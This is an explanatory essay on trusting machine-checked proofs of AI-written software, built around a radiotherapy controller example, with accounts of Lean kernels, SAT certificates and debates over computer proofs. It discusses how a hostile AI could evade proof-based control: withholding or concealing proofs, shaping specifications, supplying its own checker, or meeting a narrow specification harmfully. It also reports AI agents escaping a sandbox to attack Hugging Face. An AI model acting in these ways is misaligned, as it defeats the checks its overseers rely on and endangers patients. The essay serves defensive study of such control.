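# Can we trust proofs about AI-built systems when the proofs are too complex for people to read?

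## What does it mean to trust a proof that nobody can read?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program, or some other design, meets the requirements its makers set. The practice is decades old but still uncommon. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists an operating system core, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols among the large systems that people have verified, and adds that most verification work still happens in research projects. Proving a program correct takes a person far more work than writing it. AI systems can now do part of that work, producing the program and proof together, so proofs are starting to appear that no person has read and, in some cases, no person could read.

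Suppose a hospital needs software to control a radiotherapy machine. The machine's beam can kill the patient if it runs at full power while a metal filter is out of its path. The manufacturer asks an AI to write the controller, and the AI returns 40,000 instructions of code with a ten-million-step proof that the beam never runs at full power without the filter in place. An engineer who read one step per second would need 347 eight-hour days to finish the proof, and would probably have forgotten the beginning by then.

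Before anyone can prove anything about the forbidden state, someone has to define it exactly. The formal statement of what a system must do, or must never do, is called its specification. Here it could be a single sentence: for every sequence of inputs from the operator and the sensors, the beam is never at full power while the filter is out. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that write verified software, gives an everyday example from a banking program: for every account number and every ledger, if the ledger holds no account with that number, then opening one produces a balance of zero. Both specifications are far shorter than the programs they apply to, and both begin with "for every".

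A formal proof of the specification is a text in an equally exact language, in which every step is an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Mathematicians' ordinary proofs skip routine steps and rely on a competent reader to fill them in. A formal proof includes every step, so it is tedious for people to read but convenient for machines to check. A proof checker is a program that compares each step with the rules and accepts or rejects the proof. It does not have to find the proof.

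People and AI systems usually write formal proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. These are large programs, with editors, libraries and search procedures that fill in steps automatically, and any part of them may contain faults, so one small component, the kernel, does the final checking. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026), which uses Lean to verify part of a system for certifying computations on a blockchain, explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it. A bug in the search procedures can waste the user's time, but it can't get an invalid proof accepted as long as the kernel works correctly.

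Everything that must be right for the kernel's verdict to be right makes up the trusted base. This includes the kernel itself, the axioms behind the rules it enforces, the compiler that translates its source code, and the operating system and chip it runs on. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) divides the trusted base into a theory part, the mathematical foundations, and a code part, the software that implements them. *Metamath Zero* (2019), which describes a minimal checker, calls "trusted" a possible misnomer, because a trusted component is one whose correctness is critical, whether or not it is trustworthy. In the hospital's case, the AI, its 40,000 instructions and its ten million steps all lie outside the trusted base.

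The checker confirms only that a given text proves a given statement. That result can be correct even if the statement is not what the hospital wanted. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's official manual, The Lean Language Reference, therefore separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.

### Why passing tests is not enough

The manufacturer could not have replaced the proof with tests, because the specification covers every input and each test checks only one. Tests are cheap and find many faults, but there are too many inputs to test them all. If the controller takes ten sensor readings of 16 bits each, there are 2<sup>160</sup> possible combinations at a single moment, or about 10<sup>48</sup>, even before counting the orders in which readings can arrive. A test rig that tried a billion combinations a second for a century would cover fewer than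 one in 10<sup>29</sup> of them.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, put the point in logical form. Let Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) mean that program *P*, run on input *x* for *s* steps, has violated its specification. For any given *x* and *s*, one can settle the matter by running the program. Safety is the statement

∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*),

that is, no input and no number of steps produces a violation. Logicians class a statement of this shape as Π<sub>1</sub>. Its denial, that some input and some number of steps do produce a violation, is Σ<sub>1</sub>, and a single example establishes it. An attacker who wants to break the controller therefore needs one bad input, whereas each test the defender passes confirms one instance of a claim about all of them. Kang and Kim trace the practical version to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1970 that testing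 shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Past failures support his claim. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Major testing efforts failed to catch the bugs that made an Ariane 5 rocket explode, and the Shellshock vulnerability sat in a basic component of Unix systems for 25 years before anyone discovered it. Kang and Kim add a case from July 2026. OpenAI had tested and validated an isolated environment in which its AI agents practised hacking tasks. The agents escaped by combining vulnerabilities that no test had covered, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

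One objection is that real machines are finite. A device with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, so somebody could in principle check them all. Kang and Kim accept this, and also accept that such a check would be a proof, since the list of cases would be known to be complete. The objection holds for a controller with twenty bits of memory, which has about a million states. But ordinary computers have billions of bits, and no defender could check all the possible states.

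A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test because it does not check them one at a time. It usually relies on an invariant, a property of the machine's states that holds at the start, still holds after every step the program can take, and rules out the forbidden state. For the radiotherapy machine, a candidate is "if the beam is at full power, the filter is in place and locked". The property holds at switch-on because the beam is off. Suppose only one instruction can raise the power, and it does so only if the lock is closed. Suppose also that only one instruction can open the lock, and it does so only if the beam is off. Then neither instruction can break the property, and no other instruction affects it. The property therefore holds after one step, then after two, and by induction after any number of steps, whatever the operator types.

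The argument fits in a paragraph when the program has only two instructions. A real controller has timers, interrupts and tasks that share memory, and its invariant may need hundreds of clauses. If it has 250 clauses and the program has 40,000 instructions, showing that every instruction preserves every clause takes ten million small checks. Even if each check is easy and the AI found the invariant without any cleverness, the proof is too long for a person to read.

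### The argument for trusting it anyway

The best-known case that unread proofs can keep powerful AI under control is *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They propose that society should let advanced AI discover algorithms and write software, but deploy only software that comes with a proof of its safety. They borrow the idea of proof-carrying code from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that the recipient can check before running the program. They expect that the deployed program will generally be conventional code, because they consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily. In the hospital's case, the neural network would write the controller rather than act as the controller itself.

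Their argument for trust comes down to these steps:

1. Proofs are hard to find and cheap to check. The number of candidate texts grows exponentially with the permitted length, so finding a proof means searching an enormous space, while the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath language that takes up 300 lines of Python.
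2. The check does not depend on the motives of whoever found the proof. The checker works on the statement and the proof and on nothing else, so an honest author and a hostile one get the same verdict on the same text.
3. No author, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.
4. People who hold a specification and a reliable checker therefore need not trust the AI, or understand it, in order to rely on what it has proved.

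Finding a proof is harder than checking one, which explains both why anyone would want an AI for the task and how a much weaker party could supervise it. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, Tegmark (2023) asked how he could trust the AI, its tool and its proof if all of them are too long for any human to comprehend. He answered that it is hard to find a needle in a haystack, but easy to confirm that something is a needle once you have it in your hand.

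The more unusual claim is that a proof can be trusted regardless of the motives of whoever supplied it. An AI system could have shaped most of the evidence about itself, and Tegmark and Omohundro stress that an adversary can easily manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. If the AI wanted the hospital to install a controller that can reach the forbidden state, it would need a text that the checker would accept as a proof that the state is unreachable. If the checker and the axioms are sound, and the mathematical description of the controller is accurate, no such text exists, so greater intelligence would not help the AI find one. The AI could still decline to supply any proof or, if the specification concerned only the filter, supply a controller that keeps the filter in place but gives every patient ten times the prescribed dose.

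Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to write the specification, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". If an AI supplied its own checker, it would be judging its own work, and the second step of the argument would fail. Lean's developers see a similar hazard. In their manual, they put AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as malicious ones, and they list unaligned AI among the high-risk cases that call for the strictest checking procedure.

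Much of this reasoning is older than AI that can write proofs. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, Pollack observed in 1998 that trust in a formal proof reduces to trust in the program that checks it, whose source code can be short and readable. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the argument to a superintelligent adversary. They also claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI at or above human level, partly on the basis of Gödel's completeness theorem, a result about which statements have proofs. One can accept their argument about checking without accepting this larger claim. The checking argument is good as far as it goes, because people don't have to believe anything about the AI, but they still have to trust the checker and the specification.

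### Vericoding

In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk under the same title, Tegmark (2025) calls this arrangement "vericoding". A person writes the formal specification, an AI writes both the code and the proof that the code meets the specification, and the person then needs only a small proof checker. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which a person describes the program in plain English and accepts whatever code the AI returns, including any bugs.

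Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues tested how well 2025 models could write code and prove that it met a specification. They gave each model a specification with gaps for the code and proof, ran the verifier on the result, and returned any error messages for another attempt, up to five attempts on most tasks. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The Lean result, though the lowest, best supports the argument for trust because only Lean relies on a small kernel to check proofs. Dafny and Verus pass the logical work to automatic solvers, which are large programs and part of the trusted base.

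Most of those tasks asked for a single function. Ye and colleagues instead set 43 whole software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total and a limit of 90 minutes per attempt. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. Completion is what matters for safety, because any unproved specification leaves room for the bug it would have caught. The median run with that configuration produced about 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about seventeen lines of proof per line of code. These proofs are far shorter than ten million steps, but at that ratio the proof will become unreadable long before the program does.

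*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kafle and colleagues, 2026) uses "vericoding" more broadly, for a process that starts from a description in natural language and has the AI write the formal specification too. This is more convenient, but it gives the AI one of the two things that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to keep under human control. If the AI drafts the hospital's sentence about the beam and the filter, someone at the hospital must at least read and understand that sentence. Otherwise, nobody there will know what the ten million steps have proved.

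### What an accepted proof still depends on

Kang and Kim start from the point at which the argument for trust ends: the checker has accepted a proof of safety. They hold that the deployed system is safe only if four further conditions are met, none of which the proof itself establishes:

1. The checker must be sound, meaning that it accepts only genuine proofs from the axioms, or else one of the ten million steps may be false.
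2. The axioms must be consistent, because every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that the machine is safe.
3. The definitions must be adequate, so that "full power" and "filter out" in the specification are what the hospital means by those words.
4. The mathematical model must fit the deployed system, so that the machine in the treatment room can do nothing that the model cannot.

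## How does a small program check a proof too long for any person?

A proof checker goes through a proof one line at a time, and each line takes only a little matching of symbols. A proof that "*p* implies *p*" is short enough to show the whole procedure. The statement is obvious, but a formal proof still has to reach it from the axioms. Two are enough. Both are patterns in which any formulas may replace the capital letters, and the arrow means "implies":

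- Axiom 1: *A* → (*B* → *A*)
- Axiom 2: (*A* → (*B* → *C*)) → ((*A* → *B*) → (*A* → *C*))

Axiom 1 means that a true statement stays true whatever else one assumes. Axiom 2 means that if *A* implies "*B* implies *C*", and *A* also implies *B*, then *A* implies *C*. The only rule is modus ponens, which lets one write down *B* from *A* and *A* → *B*. The proof takes five lines.

| Line | Formula | Reason given with the line | What the checker does |
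|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*p* → ((*p* → *p*) → *p*)) → ((*p* → (*p* → *p*)) → (*p* → *p*)) | Axiom 2, with *A* = *p*, *B* = *p* → *p*, *C* = *p* | Puts these formulas into Axiom 2 and compares the result with the line, symbol by symbol |
| 2 | *p* → ((*p* → *p*) → *p*) | Axiom 1, with *A* = *p*, *B* = *p* → *p* | Does the same with Axiom 1 |
| 3 | (*p* → (*p* → *p*)) → (*p* → *p*) | Modus ponens, lines 2 and 1 | Confirms that line 1 consists of line 2, an arrow and line 3 |
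| 4 | *p* → (*p* → *p*) | Axiom 1, with *A* = *p*, *B* = *p* | Puts these formulas into Axiom 1 and compares |
| 5 | *p* → *p* | Modus ponens, lines 4 and 3 | Confirms that line 3 consists of line 4, an arrow and line 5, and that line 5 is the statement to be proved |

Few people would think of line 1 without practice, but the checker can verify it regardless of how it was found, because the reason beside it specifies which comparison to make. If somebody changed the last letter of line 4 to *q*, Axiom 1 would still produce *p* → (*p* → *p*), which would no longer match line 4, so the checker would reject the proof.

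The checker never needs to look at more than two earlier lines to check a line in the table, and the same is true in a proof of ten million lines. Line 9,000,000 might cite lines 12 and 8,999,998, and the checker would fetch those two and compare them with the new one, as it did for line 5. It has to store the earlier lines, but it never has to analyze the argument as a whole. At a thousandth of a second per line, it would check the hospital's ten million steps in under three hours.

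The last line of the proof is as certain as the first. Every instance of the two axioms is true, and modus ponens cannot lead from true statements to a false one. So line 1 is true, and each later line is true if all the lines before it are. Human checking becomes less reliable as a proof gets longer. A reader who misjudged one step in a million would make about ten mistakes in a proof of that length.

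### A finite proof about infinitely many runs

The argument about the lines of a proof is an induction, like the one about the radiotherapy machine. The obvious invariant worked for that machine, but often it has to be strengthened first. For example, suppose a water tank holds 100 litres. Once a second, its controller reads the level and opens the inlet valve for the following second only if the reading is 90 litres or less. An open valve lets in at most 5 litres a second, and people can draw off as much water as they like. The tank starts empty with the valve closed, and the forbidden state is a level above 100 litres.

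The obvious invariant to try is "the level is at most 100". It holds at the start and it excludes an overflow, but it does not survive every step. If the tank held 98 litres and the valve were open, the level could be 103 a second later. The real tank never gets into that state, but nothing in the proposed invariant rules it out. A stronger invariant does: the level is at most 100, and if the valve is open, the level is at most 95. Checking it takes four short arguments:

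- At the start the level is 0 and the valve is closed, so both halves hold.
- If the valve is open, the level is at most 95 and can rise to at most 100 within the second. If the valve is closed, the level cannot rise at all. Either way, it is still at most 100 after the step.
- If the controller opens the valve for the next second, its reading was at most 90. At most 5 litres have arrived since then, so the level is at most 95 when the new setting takes effect.
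- A level of at most 100 is not an overflow.

If people can draw off any whole number of litres from 0 to 10 each second, there are 11<sup>60</sup> possible histories for the first minute alone, about 3 × 10<sup>62</sup>, and the tank keeps running indefinitely. The four arguments still cover every history because each condition on an invariant concerns only a single state or a single step, as Kang and Kim point out. The proof does not depend on the particular numbers either. The same four arguments work if we replace 100 by any capacity *C*, 5 by the greatest inflow *f*, 95 by *C* − *f* and 90 by *C* − 2*f*, provided the tank is large enough for these values to make sense.

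Checking this proof mechanically requires a logic with a rule for induction. The rule permits the conclusion that a property holds at every step, given finite proofs that it holds at step 0 and that it holds at step *n* + 1 whenever it holds at step *n*. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a small checker, written in Python, that must confirm both the zero case and the general step before accepting an induction. The whole checker, including that rule, is 234 lines long.

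The hard part of the tank proof was finding the number 95. For a real controller, finding the invariant can take skill, luck or a lot of computing.

### Separating the search from the check

Many proof assistants require their search programs to produce a complete low-level proof for the kernel to check. This requirement is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who developed one of the first proof-checking systems in the late 1960s. Its main attraction, according to Paulson (2022) in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, is that someone who completely distrusts the supplied proof, like the hospital if the proof comes from an AI, can write the checker themselves. They then have to trust only their own program and the logic itself.

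However, complete proofs take up a lot of memory. The British computer scientist Robin Milner ran into this problem in 1972 with a proof assistant called Stanford LCF. According to Paulson, dozens of researchers shared a computer that could address little more than one megabyte of memory, and the proofs filled it. Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, did not keep the proofs. It treated "theorem" as a type of data, like "number" or "text", in a programming language called ML, and only functions that carried out the rules of the logic could produce a value of this type. Paulson's talk *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (2012) quotes the 1979 preface as saying that, however complex the procedures, "all values of type thm must be theorems".

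For the axioms above, an LCF system would have one function for each axiom and one for modus ponens. Given the theorems on lines 4 and 3 of the table, the modus ponens function would check that one is an implication and the other is its premise, then return *p* → *p* as a new theorem. If the check failed, it would return an error. Once the system had proved *p* → *p*, it could discard lines 1 to 4, because a theorem produced by a sound rule doesn't need to be checked again. Users can write any search program on top of these functions. *Extensibility and LCF* explains that such a program may build up formulas and take theorems apart in any way, but only the primitive rules can create a theorem. Isabelle still follows this design.

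Both designs keep faulty search from producing false theorems, but they give the recipient different evidence. A proof in the de Bruijn style is a file, which the hospital can give to any checker it likes. In the LCF style, the evidence is that a certain program ran and produced a theorem. The hospital would therefore have to run the AI's proof-producing program in its own copy of the system and rely on the ML compiler to enforce the restriction on theorems. The file is therefore the better choice when the author may be hostile, if there is enough memory to hold it, and memory is a much smaller problem than it was in 1972.

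### What Lean's kernel does

Lean produces such proofs. Its users write in a rich notation, often giving only a hint such as the name of a search procedure. A component called the elaborator expands this into Lean's core language, running any search procedures the user has called. According to Lean's manual, the core language is much simpler than what users write, which allows the trusted kernel to be very small.

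In the core language, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "natural number". A proof of "*p* implies *q*" is a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*. The function that returns its own input, written `fun h => h` in Lean, is therefore a proof of "*p* implies *p*". To check it, the kernel assigns *h* the type *p*, determines that the function returns *h* and so has type *p* → *p*, and compares this type with the stated theorem. This proof takes a few characters instead of five lines because Lean's rules include some of the reasoning that the other system had to derive from axioms.

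*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, describes how a checker works through a file's definitions and theorems one at a time. For each one, the checker confirms that the name is not already in use, that the stated type is a type, and that the statement contains no stray variables. For a theorem, it then works out the type of the supplied proof and tests whether that type matches the statement. Definitions of new kinds of data go through separate tests. Later theorems can refer to earlier ones by name, so the checker does not have to check the earlier proofs again.

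The guide also describes how to check proofs outside Lean. A program called an exporter writes the core-language version of a proof to a file, which anyone can check with software that shares no code with Lean. Nobody has to trust the exporter, because the outside checker can print the statements it has verified, and a person can compare them with the ones they wanted proved. The hospital could ask the AI for such a file and check it without running any of the AI's search code.

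A checker can be smaller when the logic does less in each step. The 300-line checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention is for Metamath, where nearly every step is a substitution like the ones in the table. Metamath's website lists over a dozen verifiers and explains that they only confirm that the proof as given is correct, without making any logical inferences of their own. Lean's kernel also has to carry out calculations and handle definitions of new data types, so checkers for Lean are longer. Nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, has under 5,000 lines, so a competent programmer could still read all of it.

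A short program can still have weak points. In Python, a hostile supplier could define an object whose equality test always succeeds, so that it would seem to match any statement. The 234-line checker therefore accepts only objects of the exact types defined in its own code. Kernels in everyday use have had faults too. Mario Carneiro, who wrote a Lean checker in Lean, reports that periodic news of such faults in Rocq was one reason for giving Lean a smaller kernel.

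### Unread proofs before AI

Proof-carrying code used the same division of labour in the 1990s. George Necula and Peter Lee wanted an operating system to run small programs from strangers at full speed, without supervising each memory access. Their first examples, in 1996, were packet filters, programs that decide which pieces of network traffic an application receives. The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as which areas of memory a filter may read or change, and a supplier sends a filter together with a proof. The operating system itself works out from the filter's instructions the formula that must be true for the filter to obey the policy, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula. If the supplier tampered with the code afterwards, the formula would change, and the old proof would work only if the altered code were safe too. Necula and Lee reported that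 checking took one to three milliseconds, after which the filter could run with no further checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method far beyond early uses such as type safety (the guarantee that a program does not treat one kind of data as another). In Necula and Lee's design, the operating system derives the formula to be proved from the program itself, and this step becomes more important as the properties to be proved become more ambitious. Whoever checks the hospital's proof also needs a trustworthy way to derive the formula from the program's 40,000 instructions. If the AI supplied the formula as well as the proof, it could prove something true about a different program.

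SAT solvers produce much longer unread proofs. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives such as "*p* or not *q*", and looks for values that make every clause true at once. Anyone can check a solution by substituting the values, but if the solver reports that no solution exists, there is nothing to substitute, and a bug might have made it miss one. Solvers can therefore write a certificate as they work. It is a list of additional clauses that ends with the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true.

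Suppose the clauses are "*p* or *q*", "*p* or not *q*", "not *p* or *q*" and "not *p* or not *q*". The certificate could consist of the clause "*p*" followed by the empty clause. To check "*p*", the checker assumes that *p* is false. The first clause then forces *q* to be true, which makes the second clause false. So *p* must be true, and the checker adds "*p*" to the list. Checking the empty clause needs no further assumption. Since *p* is true, the third clause forces *q* to be true, which makes the fourth clause false, so no solution exists. The checker only followed forced consequences, without guessing or trying combinations. The widely used DRAT format works mainly in this way. It also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add some that do not follow from the list but cannot make a solvable list unsolvable. The checker has a separate test for those additions.

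In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this approach to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The question was whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. They found a colouring that works up to 7,824 and proved that none of the more than 10<sup>2355</sup> colourings of the numbers up to 7,825 works. They turned each triple into two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue number, which made about 19,000 clauses in all. The solver ran for about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a certificate of almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to read it.

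Heule, Kullmann and Marek had a program check the certificate. They published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which others can rebuild the full proof. Another group later confirmed the result with a checker that had been proved correct. The 19,000 clauses still matter because the certificate is about them. A short program can generate them, and a person can read that program.

People can combine thousands of separate proofs in the same way, even if they don't know who or what wrote them. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, and asked of every pair whether the first law implies the second. Volunteers and automated provers answered all 22,028,942 questions, and Lean checked the answers. Earlier online collaborations in mathematics had relied on human moderators to review contributions,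 but people could not have reviewed over twenty million statements. About 8.2 million of the implications turned out to be true, and only 10,657 of those needed a direct proof because the rest followed by chaining and symmetry. The hardest refutation took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

### When checking is not cheap

Even very large collections of proofs can usually be checked in a practical amount of time. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, includes a 5.9-gigabyte test file of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Lean's official checker takes 33.7 minutes of processor time to check this file, the checker nanoda takes 16.0 minutes, and the fastest entry takes 63 seconds. The arena calculates these times from the number of instructions each program executes, so that results from different computers can be compared.

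However, the size of a proof does not determine how long it takes to check. In the arena, the official checker takes 0.38 seconds on a file of 3.6 megabytes, but 35.5 seconds on a file of 1.2 megabytes designed as a performance test. The difference comes from how much the checker must calculate. Lean allows a proof to state that two expressions are equal because they compute to the same value, and the kernel must then compute them. "The ten-thousandth prime is 104,729" can have a proof of one short line if the kernel is left to find the first ten thousand primes. Another short proof could require a calculation that would take years. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that checking takes time in proportion to length is about Metamath, whose proofs contain such calculations in full.

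The time needed to check a proof depends heavily on how the checker calculates. The official checker takes 14 seconds on one 111-kilobyte test file, while the fastest entry accepts the same file more than 11,000 times as quickly. The techniques that provide this speed make a checker longer and harder to read, which works against the reason for having a small one. A slow proof is not a safety problem in itself, because the hospital can set a time limit and reject any proof that exceeds it, though it will sometimes reject a good one.

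Some true statements have proofs too long for anyone to write down. Using Kurt Gödel's methods, a logician can take a set of axioms and build a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof from these axioms of fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols." If it had such a proof, it would be false, and anybody could show that the axioms had proved a falsehood by pointing to the short proof. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true. It can also be proved, by listing every text of fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols and showing that none is a proof of it. But any proof needs at least 10<sup>100</sup> symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

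That sentence is artificial, but ordinary statements can also require very long proofs if the proof system is weak. Eleven pigeons obviously do not fit into ten holes with one pigeon in each. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that in resolution, the basic method of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, the shortest proof of this kind of statement grows exponentially with the number of holes. Richer systems, including DRAT, have short proofs of it. An AI that fails to find a manageable proof of the hospital's specification may therefore need a different proof system rather than more computing time.

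Kang and Kim note that for any given set of axioms, some safe programs cannot be proved safe by a proof of any length. They also examine what one can conclude when a search finds no proof. They consider any system that combines an AI that proposes proofs, a sound checker, and a computable rule for when to give up. Such a system is right whenever it answers "yes, there is a proof", but it wrongly answers "no" for infinitely many statements that do have proofs. A better AI will find more proofs within the same budget, but when it fails, one still can't tell whether no proof exists or the next attempt would have succeeded.

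In the Equational Theories Project, one question about whether a law forces another in algebraic systems with finitely many elements remained open despite extensive efforts. Bolan and colleagues suspect that the answer is no, but they have neither a proof nor a counterexample. Mathematicians can leave such a question open, but a hospital has to decide whether to use the machine. An AI that returns no proof might have run out of time, might be concealing a proof, or might have written a controller that can kill. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system so that they can prove it safe before they deploy it, instead of building it first and hoping to prove it safe afterwards.

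## Does an unreadable proof give us knowledge of what it proves?

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, and mathematicians had to decide whether to believe an unreadable proof. Under the theorem, four colours are enough to give bordering countries different colours on any flat map where each country is in one piece.

They supposed that some maps need five colours and examined the smallest of them. No country on that map can have just three neighbours. If one did, they could merge it with a neighbour to get a smaller map, which would need only four colours. They could then put the country back and give it a colour that its three neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call a pattern reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out. Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer, so ruling out every number up to five would prove the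 theorem. Alfred Kempe thought he had done so in 1879, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that Kempe's argument failed for five neighbours.

Appel and Haken replaced Kempe's few cases with a much longer list of larger patterns. According to Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, there were 1,936 patterns, and dealing with them took thousands of hours of computing time. The proof also required a lot of work by hand. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's story that the audience at an early talk split by age. People over forty could not believe that a computer's proof was correct, while people under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were.

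### Is a computer proof an experiment?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof had changed what kind of knowledge mathematics provides. Secco and Pereira's reconstruction of his argument comes down to four steps:

1. Traditional proofs convince people, people can formalise them, and they are surveyable, meaning that a competent person can go through one and grasp it from beginning to end.
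2. The four-colour proof convinces people, and somebody could formalise it, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could work through the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. People therefore rely on the computer for part of the proof, and their grounds for relying on it are empirical, such as how well similar machines have worked.
4. The computer run was therefore an experiment, and the four-colour theorem is the first theorem that people know a posteriori (through observation) instead of a priori (through reasoning alone).

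If Tymoczko was right, mathematics is open to the same kinds of error as laboratory science, and its theorems are no longer more certain than the findings of physics.

Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" for two activities, taking in a proof as a whole and checking each step. They prefer a distinction drawn by the philosopher Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check all its steps, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is hard to survey locally but fairly easy to survey globally, since its plan fits in the two paragraphs above. Similarly, the hospital's engineers might understand the invariant and see why it rules out the forbidden state, even though none of them could check the proof's ten million steps. But an AI could also return a proof with no plan that anyone can find.

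Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. This seems right about the word "proof", but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that the computer produced one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that using a computer introduces an empirical element but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two twenty-digit numbers on paper also relies on physical facts, such as the ink not moving and their not having misread a 7 as a 1. Swart (1980) instead counted all mathematical truths as a priori, however people reach them, though he proposed a new status between conjecture and theorem.

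Dag Prawitz gives the most useful reply for someone who has to act on a proof. He agreed with Tymoczko that people know such a theorem only a posteriori, but he denied that this makes it less certain. A computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than the same report from a mathematician. The hospital relies on observation for everything else it knows about its machine, so it loses nothing if its knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical too, but it needs to know how often the checker is wrong.

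### Memory, testimony and referees

The philosopher Tyler Burge questioned whether relying on something outside one's own reasoning makes knowledge empirical. Anyone who works through a 50-line proof relies on memory, because by line 40 they are no longer looking at line 3. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge considers memory in this role "purely preservative", meaning that it keeps an earlier result available without adding to the reasons for believing it. Burge thinks hearing and reading can do the same when one person tells another about a theorem, so the second person may also come to know it a priori. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later extended this work to computer-aided proof.

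The comparison with memory holds for part of what a checker does. When the checker fetches line 12 to check line 9,000,000, it keeps an earlier result available, as memory does. But it also determines whether the new line follows, and with the fifty-line proof, the person did that.

Testimony is a closer match, and mathematicians depend on it all the time. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) points out that mathematicians often have no access to the proof of a theorem. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had told him about helping with the programming. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes papers with twenty authors in which each author understands one part and nobody understands the whole.

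Each part of Buzzard's papers has been understood by someone, but there may be nobody who has understood the hospital's ten million steps. Relying on the checker therefore differs from relying on ordinary testimony. This would be true even if the checker never made a mistake, because no one would have followed the argument it checked.

However, a person can understand the checker. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, starts from the position that belief requires a personal experience of understanding, but argues that this understanding can be of the program that checks the proof, rather than of the proof itself. He compares this to proving a general lemma once and using it many times. Someone who reads a simple checker and understands why it accepts only genuine derivations has a reason to believe every derivation it accepts. Few people at a hospital will do this themselves,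 but they can rely on the ordinary testimony of programmers who have.

Reading the checker instead of the proofs makes sense only if the checker is easier to read. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, who co-wrote a prover called NQTHM, that for years anyone who wanted to believe everything NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer than all of them together. The hospital's choice is easier, because its proof has ten million steps and the checker has under 5,000 lines.

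Pollack admits that his approach is not entirely successful philosophically. A person can learn what the checker should do by reading its source code, but needs empirical knowledge to conclude that a particular computer did it. Tymoczko's third step therefore still holds. Pollack suggests running the same checker with different compilers and processors, since he finds it incredible that independent platforms would all wrongly accept the same proof. This would not catch a mistake in the checker's own code.

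Human referees can follow the argument, but they skip steps, get tired and give up. They can also notice things they were not looking for, which no checker does.

### Do proofs need readers?

In the best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a proof does little by itself to make a theorem believable. A proof is a message, and people come to believe the theorem through what readers do with that message. A mathematician explains the idea to colleagues, and drops it if nobody finds it interesting or plausible. If it survives, referees read the proof, and then a wider audience puts it in their own terms, generalises it, connects it to other fields and uses it. Each step is another chance to find an error. De Millo and his colleagues cited an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems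 a year, and added that most are ignored.

In one of their examples, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced another proof of the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

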